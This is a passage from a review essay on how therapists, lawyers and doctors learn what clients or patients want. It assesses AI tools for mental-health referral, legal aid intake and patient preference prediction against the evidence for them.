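It is harder to answer the objection about the Barnum effect, which is people's tendency to accept a vague description as true of themselves in particular. In a classroom demonstration that Bertram Forer published in 1949, students rated their supposedly individual personality profiles as accurate, although every profile was the same. Poston and Hanson included only studies that used genuine test results. But to rule out the Barnum effect, researchers would have to give some clients genuine feedback and others a kind, plausible text that could apply to anyone. Lilienfeld and colleagues say that none of the studies ruled it out.

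A flattering generality may be good enough for treatment if it makes clients feel better, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to learn what a client wants, because a client who accepts a vague account of his wishes looks the same as one who recognises an accurate one. A questionnaire that researchers use to evaluate these assessments includes the item "The assessment captured the 'real' me", and Forer's students might well have agreed with that statement about their generic profiles.

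The whole method depends on the idea that the client's own participation matters, but the studies in the set that come closer to testing this idea give it only thin support. In the career counselling study, 26 people got feedback either in a discussion or as a finished interpretation, and the discussion did much better on the two results that Poston and Hanson counted. A later study with 46 people found only small differences, in opposite directions for two kinds of feedback. A 1954 study of 94 people found almost no difference in self-understanding between those who evaluated themselves and those whose sessions centred on the tests (*d* = 0.07).

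Very few of the studies measured what people wanted. The best example is another careers study, of 205 people. Those who had tests and feedback became somewhat more certain and specific about their career goals than those who had neither (*d* = 0.26 on each measure). Greater certainty is not always a good sign, as the students who listened to unpleasant noises showed.

### More readiness, with less effect on symptoms

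The review by Aschieri and colleagues, who include proponents of the method, found that an average of 2.7 sessions had a moderate effect on the treatment process, a small-to-moderate effect on personal growth and a small effect on symptoms. The reviewers found little research on what happens to clients during the sessions. In nine earlier studies of Therapeutic Assessment with adults, using more of its elements did not noticeably improve the results. Research has not yet shown that any single step, including the client's opening questions, produces the benefits.

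De Saeger and colleagues (2014) found in a randomised trial of Dutch patients with personality disorders that Therapeutic Assessment made patients readier for treatment but had no effect on their symptoms. This roughly fits the idea that the assessment mainly helps people decide what to work on, although feeling understood by a friendly assessor could have the same result.

Hovmand and colleagues designed a trial to study readiness for therapy in 42 patients with social phobia or avoidant personality disorder. Patients in one group list questions to "ask the psychological tests" and get the answers in conversation and in writing. The researchers expect these patients to build a relationship with the assessor, feel that someone has understood their problems, and understand themselves better. They also expect the patients' future therapist to start with more information. A machine could give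 the therapist that information without producing the other three benefits.

### A chatbot that takes the referral

Limbic Access is a chatbot that collects this kind of information on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression. Most patients refer themselves to the programme. The chatbot checks whether they live in the right area and are the right age, takes their contact details and asks if they want to add clinical information. About 97% do. They describe their problem in their own words and fill in standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and how much the problem interferes with daily life. They can then book an assessment with a clinician, who will already have their answers.

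*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who used the chatbot with 43,294 who came by other routes, such as a phone call, a web form or a family doctor. Every patient was at one of nine services run by the same provider.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
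| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to another level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 58.0% | 27.4% |

The drop in assessment time is believable, because clinicians no longer had to ask everything from the beginning. Part of the drop also came from scheduling, since the services used the chatbot's questionnaires to book shorter appointments for milder cases.

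The claim that a referral chatbot doubled the recovery rate is much harder to believe. Patients chose their own referral route, and those who refer themselves online may be more motivated than those whose doctor refers them. Rollwage and colleagues used each patient's assigned level of treatment to adjust for severity, but had no individual data on age, gender or ethnicity for patients who came by other routes.

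Their own figures suggest that these differences matter. About 3% of chatbot users gave only the minimum details, so their clinicians learned nothing extra about their symptoms. Of those who finished treatment, 46.9% recovered, compared with 58.7% of the chatbot users who gave full information and 27.4% of the patients who came by other routes. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between those last two groups was therefore present without any extra clinical information. Only 153 of the people who gave minimum details finished treatment, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the patients differed or that using the chatbot had some other benefit.

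Rollwage and colleagues reply that in a separate study, services that adopted the chatbot had better overall recovery rates than similar services that did not. This is a good argument that the effect is not due entirely to which patients chose the chatbot, but the services were not randomised either. Six of the 2023 paper's eight authors worked for Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot. A seventh was its paid consultant, and all seven held shares in the company.

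### Realising that one needs help

Habicht and colleagues (2024), most of them from the same company, studied about 129,400 patients at 28 services. Sin (2024) reports in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* that referrals rose by 15% at the 14 services that introduced the chatbot and by 6% at 14 similar services without it. The rise was larger among people from ethnic minorities (29%) and non-binary people (179%). Waiting times did not differ significantly, so the few days saved in the earlier study may depend on how a service uses the chatbot.

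Some users said the chatbot had helped them recognise that they needed treatment. This was one of nine themes in 42,332 comments that patients left after their referral, and Asian and Black patients mentioned it more often than white patients. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* points out that the comments averaged 51 characters, about one short sentence. The commenters had also all completed a referral, and some would presumably have recognised the need anyway.

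Sin thinks that filling in symptom questionnaires can itself help people see that they need treatment. Someone who ticks "nearly every day" several times in a row may notice for the first time how bad the past two weeks have been. If this is right, a machine can help people work out what they want simply by asking, although a paper form with the same questions might work as well. The researchers also ran a randomised comparison of the AI version with an ordinary web form and a simpler chatbot. Participants liked the AI version best, but they were only imagining that they were seeking help.

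A patient who recognises that she needs treatment may still not know what she wants from it. She may know that she wants help with her anxiety, but not whether she wants to go back to work, leave her job or stop quarrelling with her sister about it.

### The report on the clinician's screen

The chatbot now also interprets what patients tell it. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the report the chatbot writes for the clinician. The report gives the patient's risk level, followed by the problems the model rates as most likely. It then lists what the patient expects from support, which conditions reach a clinical threshold, and which condition the patient considers the main concern.

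The report sensibly keeps the model's inference separate from the patient's answer. If the model infers depression and the patient names panic attacks, the clinician can see the difference and ask about it. But the inference comes first, and a clinician who reads it before meeting the patient may anchor on it.

Mircea and colleagues, writing for Limbic, asked 131 clinicians to rate their recent assessments with and without the report. On a scale from 0 to 6, wellbeing averaged 4.7 with the report and 3.8 without it, and ease of carrying out the assessment averaged 4.6 and 4.0. The clearest practical gains were in feeling prepared and finishing on time. The clinicians did not feel significantly more successful in accomplishing what they wanted to. They knew which assessments had come with a report, and the patients in the two sets of assessments may have differed.

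The survey did not test whether the reports were accurate, or whether patients would have recognised their own concerns in them. Asking patients to approve the report would help catch plain errors, such as the wrong medication. It would be a weaker check on whether the report correctly describes what they want, given the Barnum effect and the experiments in which people accept altered records of their own answers.

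### What a machine can take over

The evidence is good enough to let a machine check eligibility, collect contact details, give standard questionnaires and book the appointment. It can also flag a risk of suicide, if somebody acts on the warning quickly, and draft the summary, if the clinician treats it as a draft and goes back to the patient's own words.

The case for letting AI decide what the patient wants to change is weaker. A model might correctly infer from Ain's scores that he was anxious, and a service might then record "reduce anxiety" as his goal. He would have started treatment without the question about leaving home. No study here shows that only a human could have helped him find that question, and a chatbot could certainly have asked when the trouble began. But the trials that found patients were more ready for treatment used human assessors, and the Limbic studies did not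 measure whether patients became clearer about what they wanted.

For now, a chatbot may help most with a patient's goals by leaving the clinician more time to discuss them. But in the services that Rollwage and colleagues studied, assessments became about 13 minutes shorter, so the time saved did not go into a longer conversation with the same patient.

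## Legal client interviews: who sets the goal of a case

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adopt with their own changes. Rule 1.2, reprinted in the ABA's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of a case and to consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle a civil case and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to have a jury and whether to testify.

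Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to explain enough for the client to make an informed decision. Rule 2.1 requires independent and candid advice, which may cover money, family and morals as well as law. This explanation and advice can easily change the objective the lawyer must then follow.

The D.C. Bar accepts, in its comments on Rule 1.2, that lawyers sometimes can't clearly separate a client's objectives from the means of pursuing them. It leaves technical and tactical questions to the lawyer, but tells lawyers to defer to clients about expense and harm to other people. For example, a tenant might refuse to call her neighbour as a witness because the landlord could evict him next. Choosing witnesses is normally a tactical question, but here the tenant is also deciding whether to risk her neighbour's home to win her case.

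### The client who would not admit guilt

In 2011, Robert McCoy stood trial in Louisiana for murdering three members of his estranged wife's family. He said he had been out of the state at the time. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and that McCoy's best chance of avoiding execution was to admit the killings and ask for mercy. McCoy told him not to, but English told the jury that McCoy was guilty. The jury returned three death verdicts.

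In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that McCoy should have a new trial because a defendant has the right to choose the objective of his defence, even when his lawyer's experience suggests that admitting guilt offers the best chance of avoiding the death penalty. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that a defendant might care most about not admitting that he killed his own family. He might also think that life in prison is not worth having, and prefer even a small chance of acquittal. McCoy's lawyer, English, may have been right about the odds, although admitting guilt did not save his client. But he could not work out from the odds which of these mattered most to McCoy.

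The ruling protects clients who say what they want. McCoy had objected repeatedly and clearly. In an earlier case, *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), a lawyer explained a similar plan to his client several times, and the client neither agreed nor objected. The Court held that the lawyer could go ahead. A client who has not yet worked out an objective therefore has less protection, so how the lawyer asks matters a good deal.

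### Letting the client finish

David Binder and Susan Price set out a method for this in *Legal Interviewing and Counseling* (1977), the textbook that introduced the client-centred approach. The client first describes the problem and the result they hope for, then tells the story from the beginning with few interruptions. The lawyer waits until the story is finished to ask for the details that particular legal claims require. Finally, the lawyer and client list the possible solutions, with the likely good and bad consequences of each, and the client weighs them.

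The open account comes first because early questions narrow what the client talks about. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, recall an interview one of them held as a new lawyer with a woman who swore that someone was harming her with a voodoo doll. Her claim sounded like a joke or something the law could not help with. After enough questions, the lawyer learned that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

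Current teaching follows much the same order. CALI's *Preliminary Fact Gathering*, a chapter in a free online textbook, advises lawyers to hold their questions until the client reaches a stopping point. It also advises them to ask "What do you want?" early on and again when they start giving advice, because by then the client knows more about what is possible and the answer may have changed. CALI's *Client Counseling*, a later chapter, covers the legal, financial and social consequences of each option for the particular client, so two tenants with identical court papers may need different advice.

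Critics have long argued that lawyers steer clients even when they try not to. In *Lawyer Advice and Client Autonomy* (1991), the law professor William Simon described defending a woman he called Mrs. Jones, who was accused of leaving the scene of a minor car accident. When the prosecutor offered a plea deal, Simon laid out the arguments on both sides, including that a plea would deny her justice, and she chose to go to trial. A more experienced colleague then went over much the same considerations in a different order, without mentioning justice, and she took the deal.

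This is close to a failure of procedure invariance, but it is only one case, and Mrs. Jones had also had more time to think by the second conversation.

In *The Counselor-at-Law*, Cochran, DiPippa and Peters (2014) propose a collaborative model instead. The client still controls most decisions, but the lawyer structures the process and gives advice that is likely to lead to wise decisions. This seems more realistic than asking lawyers to be neutral, but it also gives a lawyer more room to talk clients into whatever the lawyer would have chosen.

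### A tenant who wants to fight

Suppose Denise rents a flat in San Bernardino, California. She lost shifts at work and fell two months behind on the rent, and her landlord has filed for eviction. Her bedroom ceiling has leaked since the winter. She goes to a legal aid office, which gives free help to people on low incomes, and says she wants to fight the eviction.

The lawyer lets Denise talk. She says the landlord ignored her messages about the ceiling and taped the notice to her door, where the neighbours could read it. She mentions that she had been thinking of moving closer to her sister when the school year ends in seven weeks. The lawyer asks what Denise would do if she won. She hasn't thought about it, but says she probably wouldn't stay long. She is afraid that she will have to leave next week, and that her sister's landlord will find an eviction when he checks her record.

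They go through the options. At a trial, the leak might give her a defence and reduce the rent she owes. If she won, she could stay, but if she lost, she might have to leave within weeks, owing money and with a judgment against her. She could also look for emergency help with the rent and keep the flat. Or the lawyer could use the leak to negotiate, asking the landlord to give her eight weeks and drop the case. Denise chooses to negotiate. She still wants the landlord to admit that he ignored the leak, and the lawyer agrees to ask for that too.

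The lawyer could have missed this objective at the start by taking "fight" as an instruction to go to trial. The lawyer could also have changed it later. Legal aid lawyers have other tenants waiting, and an agreement takes less time than a trial, so the lawyer may have described the risk of losing a little more vividly than the chance of winning. Denise would sound just as sure of her choice whether or not this had swayed her. The lawyer can check by asking her the next day, before she signs anything, to explain in her own words why she prefers the agreement. If she can only repeat the lawyer's reasons, they should go through the options again.

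### The same tenant at an AI intake form

Before Denise reaches a lawyer, someone has to find out whether the office can take her case, and AI is starting to do part of this intake work. LSC's *Why is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster than Other Legal Professionals?* describes a May 2025 survey of 112 legal aid professionals, which found that 74% of their organisations used AI for some part of their work. LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports that Legal Aid of North Carolina was testing a voice agent that conducts first interviews at any hour and in several languages.

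Denise might use a chatbot like the one in the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025), a prototype students built with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino. It asks about income and household size, then asks the tenant to describe what is happening and follows up with questions such as whether court papers have arrived. It writes a summary for the staff, who decide whether to take the case. In 16 invented scenarios, it agreed with human experts about eligibility roughly 90% of the time and never turned away anyone who qualified. One intake staff member said it "asked all the questions I would have asked."

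The summary is supposed to include the client's stated goals. Denise's would probably read "eviction for unpaid rent, court papers received, wants to fight the eviction", which would be correct, but a lawyer who read it in a hurry might start preparing for trial. The chatbot ends by asking if there is anything else the office should know, but Denise would have to realise that her sister and the school year were relevant.

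The form could also change her objective by leaving out a fact. In one test, a tenant with an eviction case also had mould, and the chatbot's summary did not flag the possible claim about it. If the same happened with Denise's ceiling, her lawyer might not know she had anything to bargain with. She might then settle for two weeks instead of eight and believe this was what she wanted.

Software can also push more directly. Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, tested language models on intake rules for tenants in Missouri. An early version of their tool suggested that tenants work things out with their landlord. They corrected this by telling the model to check eligibility and not to give advice. With the early version, Denise would have heard the suggestion before any lawyer asked her what she wanted.

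The corrected tool responds that the person seems to qualify, that they don't seem to, or with another question. Across eight models and 48 combinations of a tenant's story with an office's rules, only 3 of the 384 responses wrongly turned someone away. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, scored 0.82 out of 1 on F1, an overall measure that combines two kinds of accuracy. An experienced legal aid lawyer read 11 full conversations and found that in 63% of them the tool had missed follow-up questions that would have improved the intake. These models are old, and newer ones probably ask better questions.

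### Questions that help with sorting

Steenhuis and Harvey studied such questions in FETCH, a system that matches people's problems to the right kind of lawyer for the Oregon State Bar. They wrote 200 scenarios in which one hidden fact should change the category. In one, a person asks for advice on separating from a partner. This sounds like an ordinary divorce, but the hidden fact that the partner has cut off access to their bank account moves the case to domestic violence.

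Steenhuis and Harvey found that cheap models sorted cases well but asked poor questions, and that better prompts did not solve the problem. When they added the more expensive GPT-5, the questions brought out relevant facts and made the sorting more accurate. The results varied by area of law, and Steenhuis and Harvey recommend separate screening questions for sensitive areas such as domestic violence.

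Seven members of the Oregon State Bar's staff also commented on an early version. They noted that asking what kind of help a person wanted, or whether the person wanted a lawyer at all, did not necessarily help to choose between two legal categories. That is reasonable for a referral tool, because Denise needs a housing lawyer whether she wants to stay in the flat or leave it. But it means that designers can improve a sorting tool by removing the question that client-centred interviewers consider critical. Removing it does some harm if the lawyer sees a completed form and assumes that somebody has already asked the question, but not if the lawyer asks it later.

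Law firms have their own reasons for asking some questions and not others. LawSites' *Eve Launches AI Intake Platform with Voice Agent for Plaintiffs Firms* (2025) describes a voice agent for personal injury and employment cases that follows the script a firm gives its human staff. If a caller mentions a head injury, the agent can ask more about it, because a brain injury could make the case worth much more money. The caller may want the money too, but someone who mainly wants her old job back could start to think of her case as a claim for money after answering many questions about its value.

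### Guessing the goal from similar clients

A legal aid office could go further and train a model on its closed cases. Suppose most tenants in those cases with Denise's income, arrears and court date agreed to move out. The model then predicts that she wants time to move and a clean record, although she has only said that she wants to fight.

In this example the prediction is right, and seeing it might remind a lawyer to ask about moving. But it could also lead the lawyer to open with the agreement, and Denise might then accept it without hearing that the leak could help her at trial. She would get the same eight weeks, but might never mention that she wanted the landlord to admit anything.

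The training data are a bigger problem. Closed cases record what tenants accepted, and some tenants accepted an agreement because their lawyer was busy or because nobody had noticed the mould. If lawyers use the model's predictions to decide what to offer first, more tenants will accept agreements. The next version of the model would then assign an even higher probability to tenants wanting agreements, and its accuracy would go up when measured against the office's files.

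The next tenant might have the same income, arrears and court date as Denise but would do almost anything to stay, because her mother's dialysis clinic is across the road. Her file would look like Denise's until somebody asked her what she wanted. Even when the model correctly predicts what a client wants, the lawyer still needs the client's permission to settle.

The ABA's main guidance on these tools, Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), applies the existing rules to generative AI. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. The lawyer should also tell the client about the tool when its output will influence a significant decision in the case, and may not leave work that requires professional judgment to the tool alone. If a prediction determined the first offer to the landlord, the lawyer should probably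 tell Denise. The opinion does not specifically cover tools that predict a client's objective, but Rule 1.2 still applies to them, so the lawyer would still have to ask Denise what she wants.

### Legal mistakes and unusual wishes

Researchers have also tested whether models can interview clients in place of a lawyer. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 461 Chinese and American court cases into simulated clients who know only their own side of the story. The model has up to ten turns to ask questions before it writes a legal memo. The best of 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.707 out of 1 for gathering information and 0.562 for legal reasoning.

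Every case came in four versions, with a client who was cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. The models did fairly well with adversarial clients, who challenged them. They did worse with withdrawn clients, who said little, and with dependent ones, who deferred to the lawyer. Dependent clients are probably also the most likely to adopt an objective that the interviewer suggests, though the test did not measure this.

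Zhang and colleagues also found that models tended to accept the client's view of the case. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and wrote a memo faithful to the conversation. But it followed the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether the bonus had any basis in the contract, and it scored zero on the legal issues.

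A good lawyer would have corrected that client. But a lawyer has to correct a client's mistakes about the law while respecting the client's goal, and clients often express both in the same sentence. When Denise says she wants to fight, she may be wrong about her chances at trial, but she is also saying something about how the landlord has treated her. English had good reasons to doubt McCoy's alibi, but he also overrode what McCoy wanted from the trial. Training a model to be more sceptical of its clients could teach it to make the same mistake. The five measures in DLawBench cover facts, questions, legal issues and support for claims, but none separately scores whether the model found out what the client wanted.

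Many people now discuss their legal options with a general chatbot, without a lawyer. Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, examined 1,367 chatbot conversations with legal content. In 52% of them, users mainly asked for advice about their own rights and options, such as whether a landlord could evict them for something. The median conversation had two messages from the user, which leaves little room for the user to explain the situation freely and then answer probing questions. In 31.4% of the 972 conversations where people sought practical or personal guidance, they asked for it only after their first message.

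In an earlier experiment with a GPT-4 legal assistant, *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), 71% of queries contained open-ended questions that left the structure of the answer to the model. The model therefore also determined which options were mentioned and in what order, which is roughly what Simon's colleague changed for Mrs. Jones.

Courts and legal aid groups have started to check their chatbots' answers. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) describes an audit of a family law chatbot run by the Nevada courts. Reviewers rated its answers in 1,462 sessions. They judged about 46% helpful and actionable, meaning correct and with a clear next step, and 1% harmful. But a helpful and actionable answer can still serve the wrong goal. If Denise asked a housing chatbot how to fight her eviction, it could correctly tell her which form to file and by what date, and so lead her toward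 a trial she didn't much want.

These studies measured whether AI intake software sorted cases correctly, collected facts, asked clear questions or gave sound answers. None measured whether using it changed what clients wanted, or whether their lawyers went on to pursue those goals. A legal aid office could investigate this by randomly assigning eligible tenants to a human or an AI interview and having someone outside the case ask them a day later what they want. It would also need to ask again after the case closed, because a tenant who has just agreed to move out may not yet know whether she minds.

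## Predicting what a patient who cannot speak would choose

A lawyer who doubts a prediction about Denise can ask her, but doctors often cannot ask their patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to make an important decision about their treatment when it came up.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a married woman of 26, called S, whose heart stopped at home. She was resuscitated, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want this to continue.

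Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, they should try to decide as S would if she could, even if they would choose differently for themselves. The best guide would be an *advance directive*, a document in which people state, while they still can, which treatments they would want or who should decide for them. Like most people, S never wrote one. Funer and Hempeler note that existing directives are often too vague for the decision at hand. Relatives then have to work from what the patient said, did and cared about. If nobody knows these things, the decision rests on the patient's best interests, judged by what a reasonable person would want.

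### How often relatives guess right

Researchers can't check a surrogate's decision against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so they test surrogates paired with patients who can still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 such studies. In a typical scenario, the patient imagines being in a coma and on a breathing machine after a stroke, with a doctor who thinks recovery unlikely after a few months. The patient says whether doctors should try to restart his or her heart if it stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

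Earp and colleagues call this only slightly better than chance. That is a little harsh if chance means a coin toss, but a coin toss is a poor comparison because a stranger can do well by always guessing the most common answer when most people agree. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule close to this. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. Where a scenario gave no numbers, they went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%, even though the rule used no information about the patients themselves and the surrogates were mostly their close relatives. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the scenarios that could be used were easier.

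Shalowitz and colleagues also found that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than the default next of kin, and that talking about treatment beforehand didn't help. But the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were noticeably more accurate, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher.

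### Predicting from other people's answers

In 2014, the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would replace the simple rule with a large survey. Thousands of people would report their age, religion, education, attitudes and experience of illness, and say which treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which answers.

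A doctor enters the patient's condition and characteristics into the model and gets back a probability. Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, the doctor has strong evidence that he would too. For S, the model might predict that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

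Suppose a survey sorts people into two equally large groups. In one, 90% would refuse a treatment, and in the other, 60% would accept it. The model does best by predicting the majority answer in each group. It will then be wrong about 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, which makes it right 75% of the time overall. Surveying more people won't fix these errors. The model can improve only if the survey identifies characteristics that divide people more sharply.

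Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the prediction. Doctors and relatives could treat it as one thing to discuss, follow it unless a surrogate objects, or follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. A mistaken prediction does much more harm in the last case, because the family has to show that it is wrong.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

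Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would draw on what S had written. They would fine-tune a large language model, training it further on a smaller collection of text so that its output shifts towards that text. With permission from S or her surrogate, the collection might include her emails, social media posts and medical records. Developers could train the model on her medical records more times than on, say, her shopping history, so that the medical records count for more. The collection could also include S's answers to a questionnaire about treatment, if she had filled one in, and her relatives' answers about her.

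The doctor would then describe her condition and ask the model whether she would want tube feeding. Ideally, the model would also estimate how certain she would be and how much she would want her family involved. It might predict that she would want to continue, even though most women like her would not.

Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that such a model adds little. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family can read the message. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, using general patterns from its original training. That answer may sound like S but be no more personal than the survey's. Fine-tuning also strips out who she was writing to, when, and whether she was joking.

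Marchegiani would use AI to search the patient's messages and show the relevant ones word for word, with their dates and context. This seems better suited to S's family, because her husband and parents could argue about what a particular message meant. The argument for this approach is weaker when the evidence is hundreds of small remarks, none of them decisive. A model might detect a pattern in them that a reader would miss, but the family would have no good way to check it.

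### The prototype that scored 70.6%

Nobody has yet completed and tested the language model that Earp and colleagues proposed. The closest thing is a prototype that uses other machine-learning methods. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The data came from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and the third used richer information about individual preferences.

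The best accuracy was 70.6%, on people whose answers the model had not seen in training. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners. The comparison is fair because both predicted the same people's answers.

But the best model's score also needs to be compared with that of a program that always answers "yes". In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that 65.2% of respondents in the Swiss part of the same survey wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811, the program would have been right about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than the best model. The model was also tested on only one familiar question, so the result is little guide to how well it would predict choices about feeding tubes or dialysis.

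More personal data may improve predictions less than one would expect. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 some of a person's treatment choices and had it predict others. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

### Whether the answer key is right

Meier and colleagues also asked respondents how likely a 70-year-old who receives CPR outside a hospital is to survive to discharge. Only 9.3% assessed the chances correctly, and those who overestimated them were more likely to want CPR. A model trained on this survey learns the stated preferences of people who mostly misjudged what CPR can do.

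Discussing the facts can change what patients choose. In a Swiss hospital trial, *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making*, some patients had a conversation about resuscitation that covered the outcomes they could expect. In the comparison group, 37.2% preferred not to be resuscitated. Among patients who had the conversation, the proportion was about 1.37 times as high, or roughly half, and they were less uncertain about the decision. The doctors may have steered some of them, as Simon and his colleague did with Mrs. Jones. Either way, a model that correctly predicted these patients' choices before the conversation would have been wrong about many of them afterwards.

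Substituted judgment means working out what the patient would decide now, presumably with a doctor there to explain the situation. A survey answer given at home years earlier is only a rough substitute. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, acknowledge critics' argument that people often can't tell how they will decide until they are in the situation, and that their preferences may change in response to it. If so, testing a model against people's forecasts of their own wishes risks being circular. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest adding evidence comparing how similar people responded when they fell ill with how they had expected to respond.

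Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, arguing that hypothetical scenarios are the best test available. They also propose studying people close to losing capacity, comparing the model's predictions with what those people say shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. Even a recovered patient may have changed too much to confirm what they would have said before.

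They also agree with a critic that a predictor should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, which may not be the one the patient would choose. For example, someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that he needs and, on reflection, wants. This goal is sensible, but it makes the 70.6% harder to interpret, because the test would count it as an error if a model recommended the drip and the patient had said no.

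### Reasons, old posts and relatives

A year before the prototype appeared, two members of the team, Starke and Jox, argued against the personalised predictor in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024). They said that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the patient's own reasoning, which comes from knowing the person and their story. A language model might also fall back on whatever view was most common in its training data.

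Earp and colleagues reply that relatives don't have to meet this standard. If a grandfather told his family that he would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they can respect his wish without knowing his reasons. Earp and colleagues treat the influence of the original training data as a technical problem to solve by adjusting the fine-tuning. They add that a model could offer reasons for people to check, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

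The grandfather's case is a good answer to the demand for reasons, but he told his family what he wanted. When a model infers a wish that nobody heard the patient express, the reasons matter more, because the family has nothing else by which to judge the inference. The 1990 email would help them a great deal, though it would help just as much if a search had found it. A reason the model composed itself might be invented.

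Other critics doubt that digital traces show what a person really cares about, since people present a flattering version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues agree that this often happens and would rather use interviews, questionnaires and medical records where possible. They add that people may also give polished answers in a conversation about end-of-life care, for example by playing up their religious or family values. That is probably true, but a doctor can ask follow-up questions.

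*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on medical records containing these orders could treat mistrust of hospitals as a wish for more treatment, and then predict that wish for a Black patient who may not have it.

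The objection about relatives is that they would find it hard to argue with a number on a screen. S's father might know that she changed her mind after a cousin's accident and still feel that he has to disprove the computer. Earp and colleagues answer that families already have to defend their views when they disagree with doctors. They would make the predictor optional and leave relatives and clinicians responsible for the decision. Disagreeing with the model might even help relatives notice when they are arguing for what they want themselves rather than what the patient would want.

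Many people seem willing to accept the use of a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% of whom would want a predictor used to help decide their treatment if a car accident left them unable to decide. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else were in favour. However, the people in both studies were judging an idea, and none had seen a predictor contradict a patient's relative.

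The case for prediction is strongest when a patient has no relatives or friends. A stranger will then make the decision, and even a survey estimate may be better than the stranger's guess.

### Helping people decide while they still can

Funer and Hempeler accept predictors as a fallback, but they want developers to concentrate on tools that help people write advance directives, so that fewer patients end up like S. This is partly because a person's own statement is usually a better guide than an inference. They also quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that an advance directive is an act as well as a piece of evidence. A woman who signs a refusal of tube feeding is exercising her right to refuse it, which a model can't do for her, however accurately it predicts her choice.

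Some tools already exist. PREPARE for Your Care, a website, takes people through their values, helps them talk to relatives and doctors, and lets them record their preferences. An app called DiAD simulates future health states so users can consider which they would find acceptable. According to one review that Funer and Hempeler cite, web-based programmes improved people's knowledge and led more of them to document their wishes. Another review found American apps limited in quality and scope.

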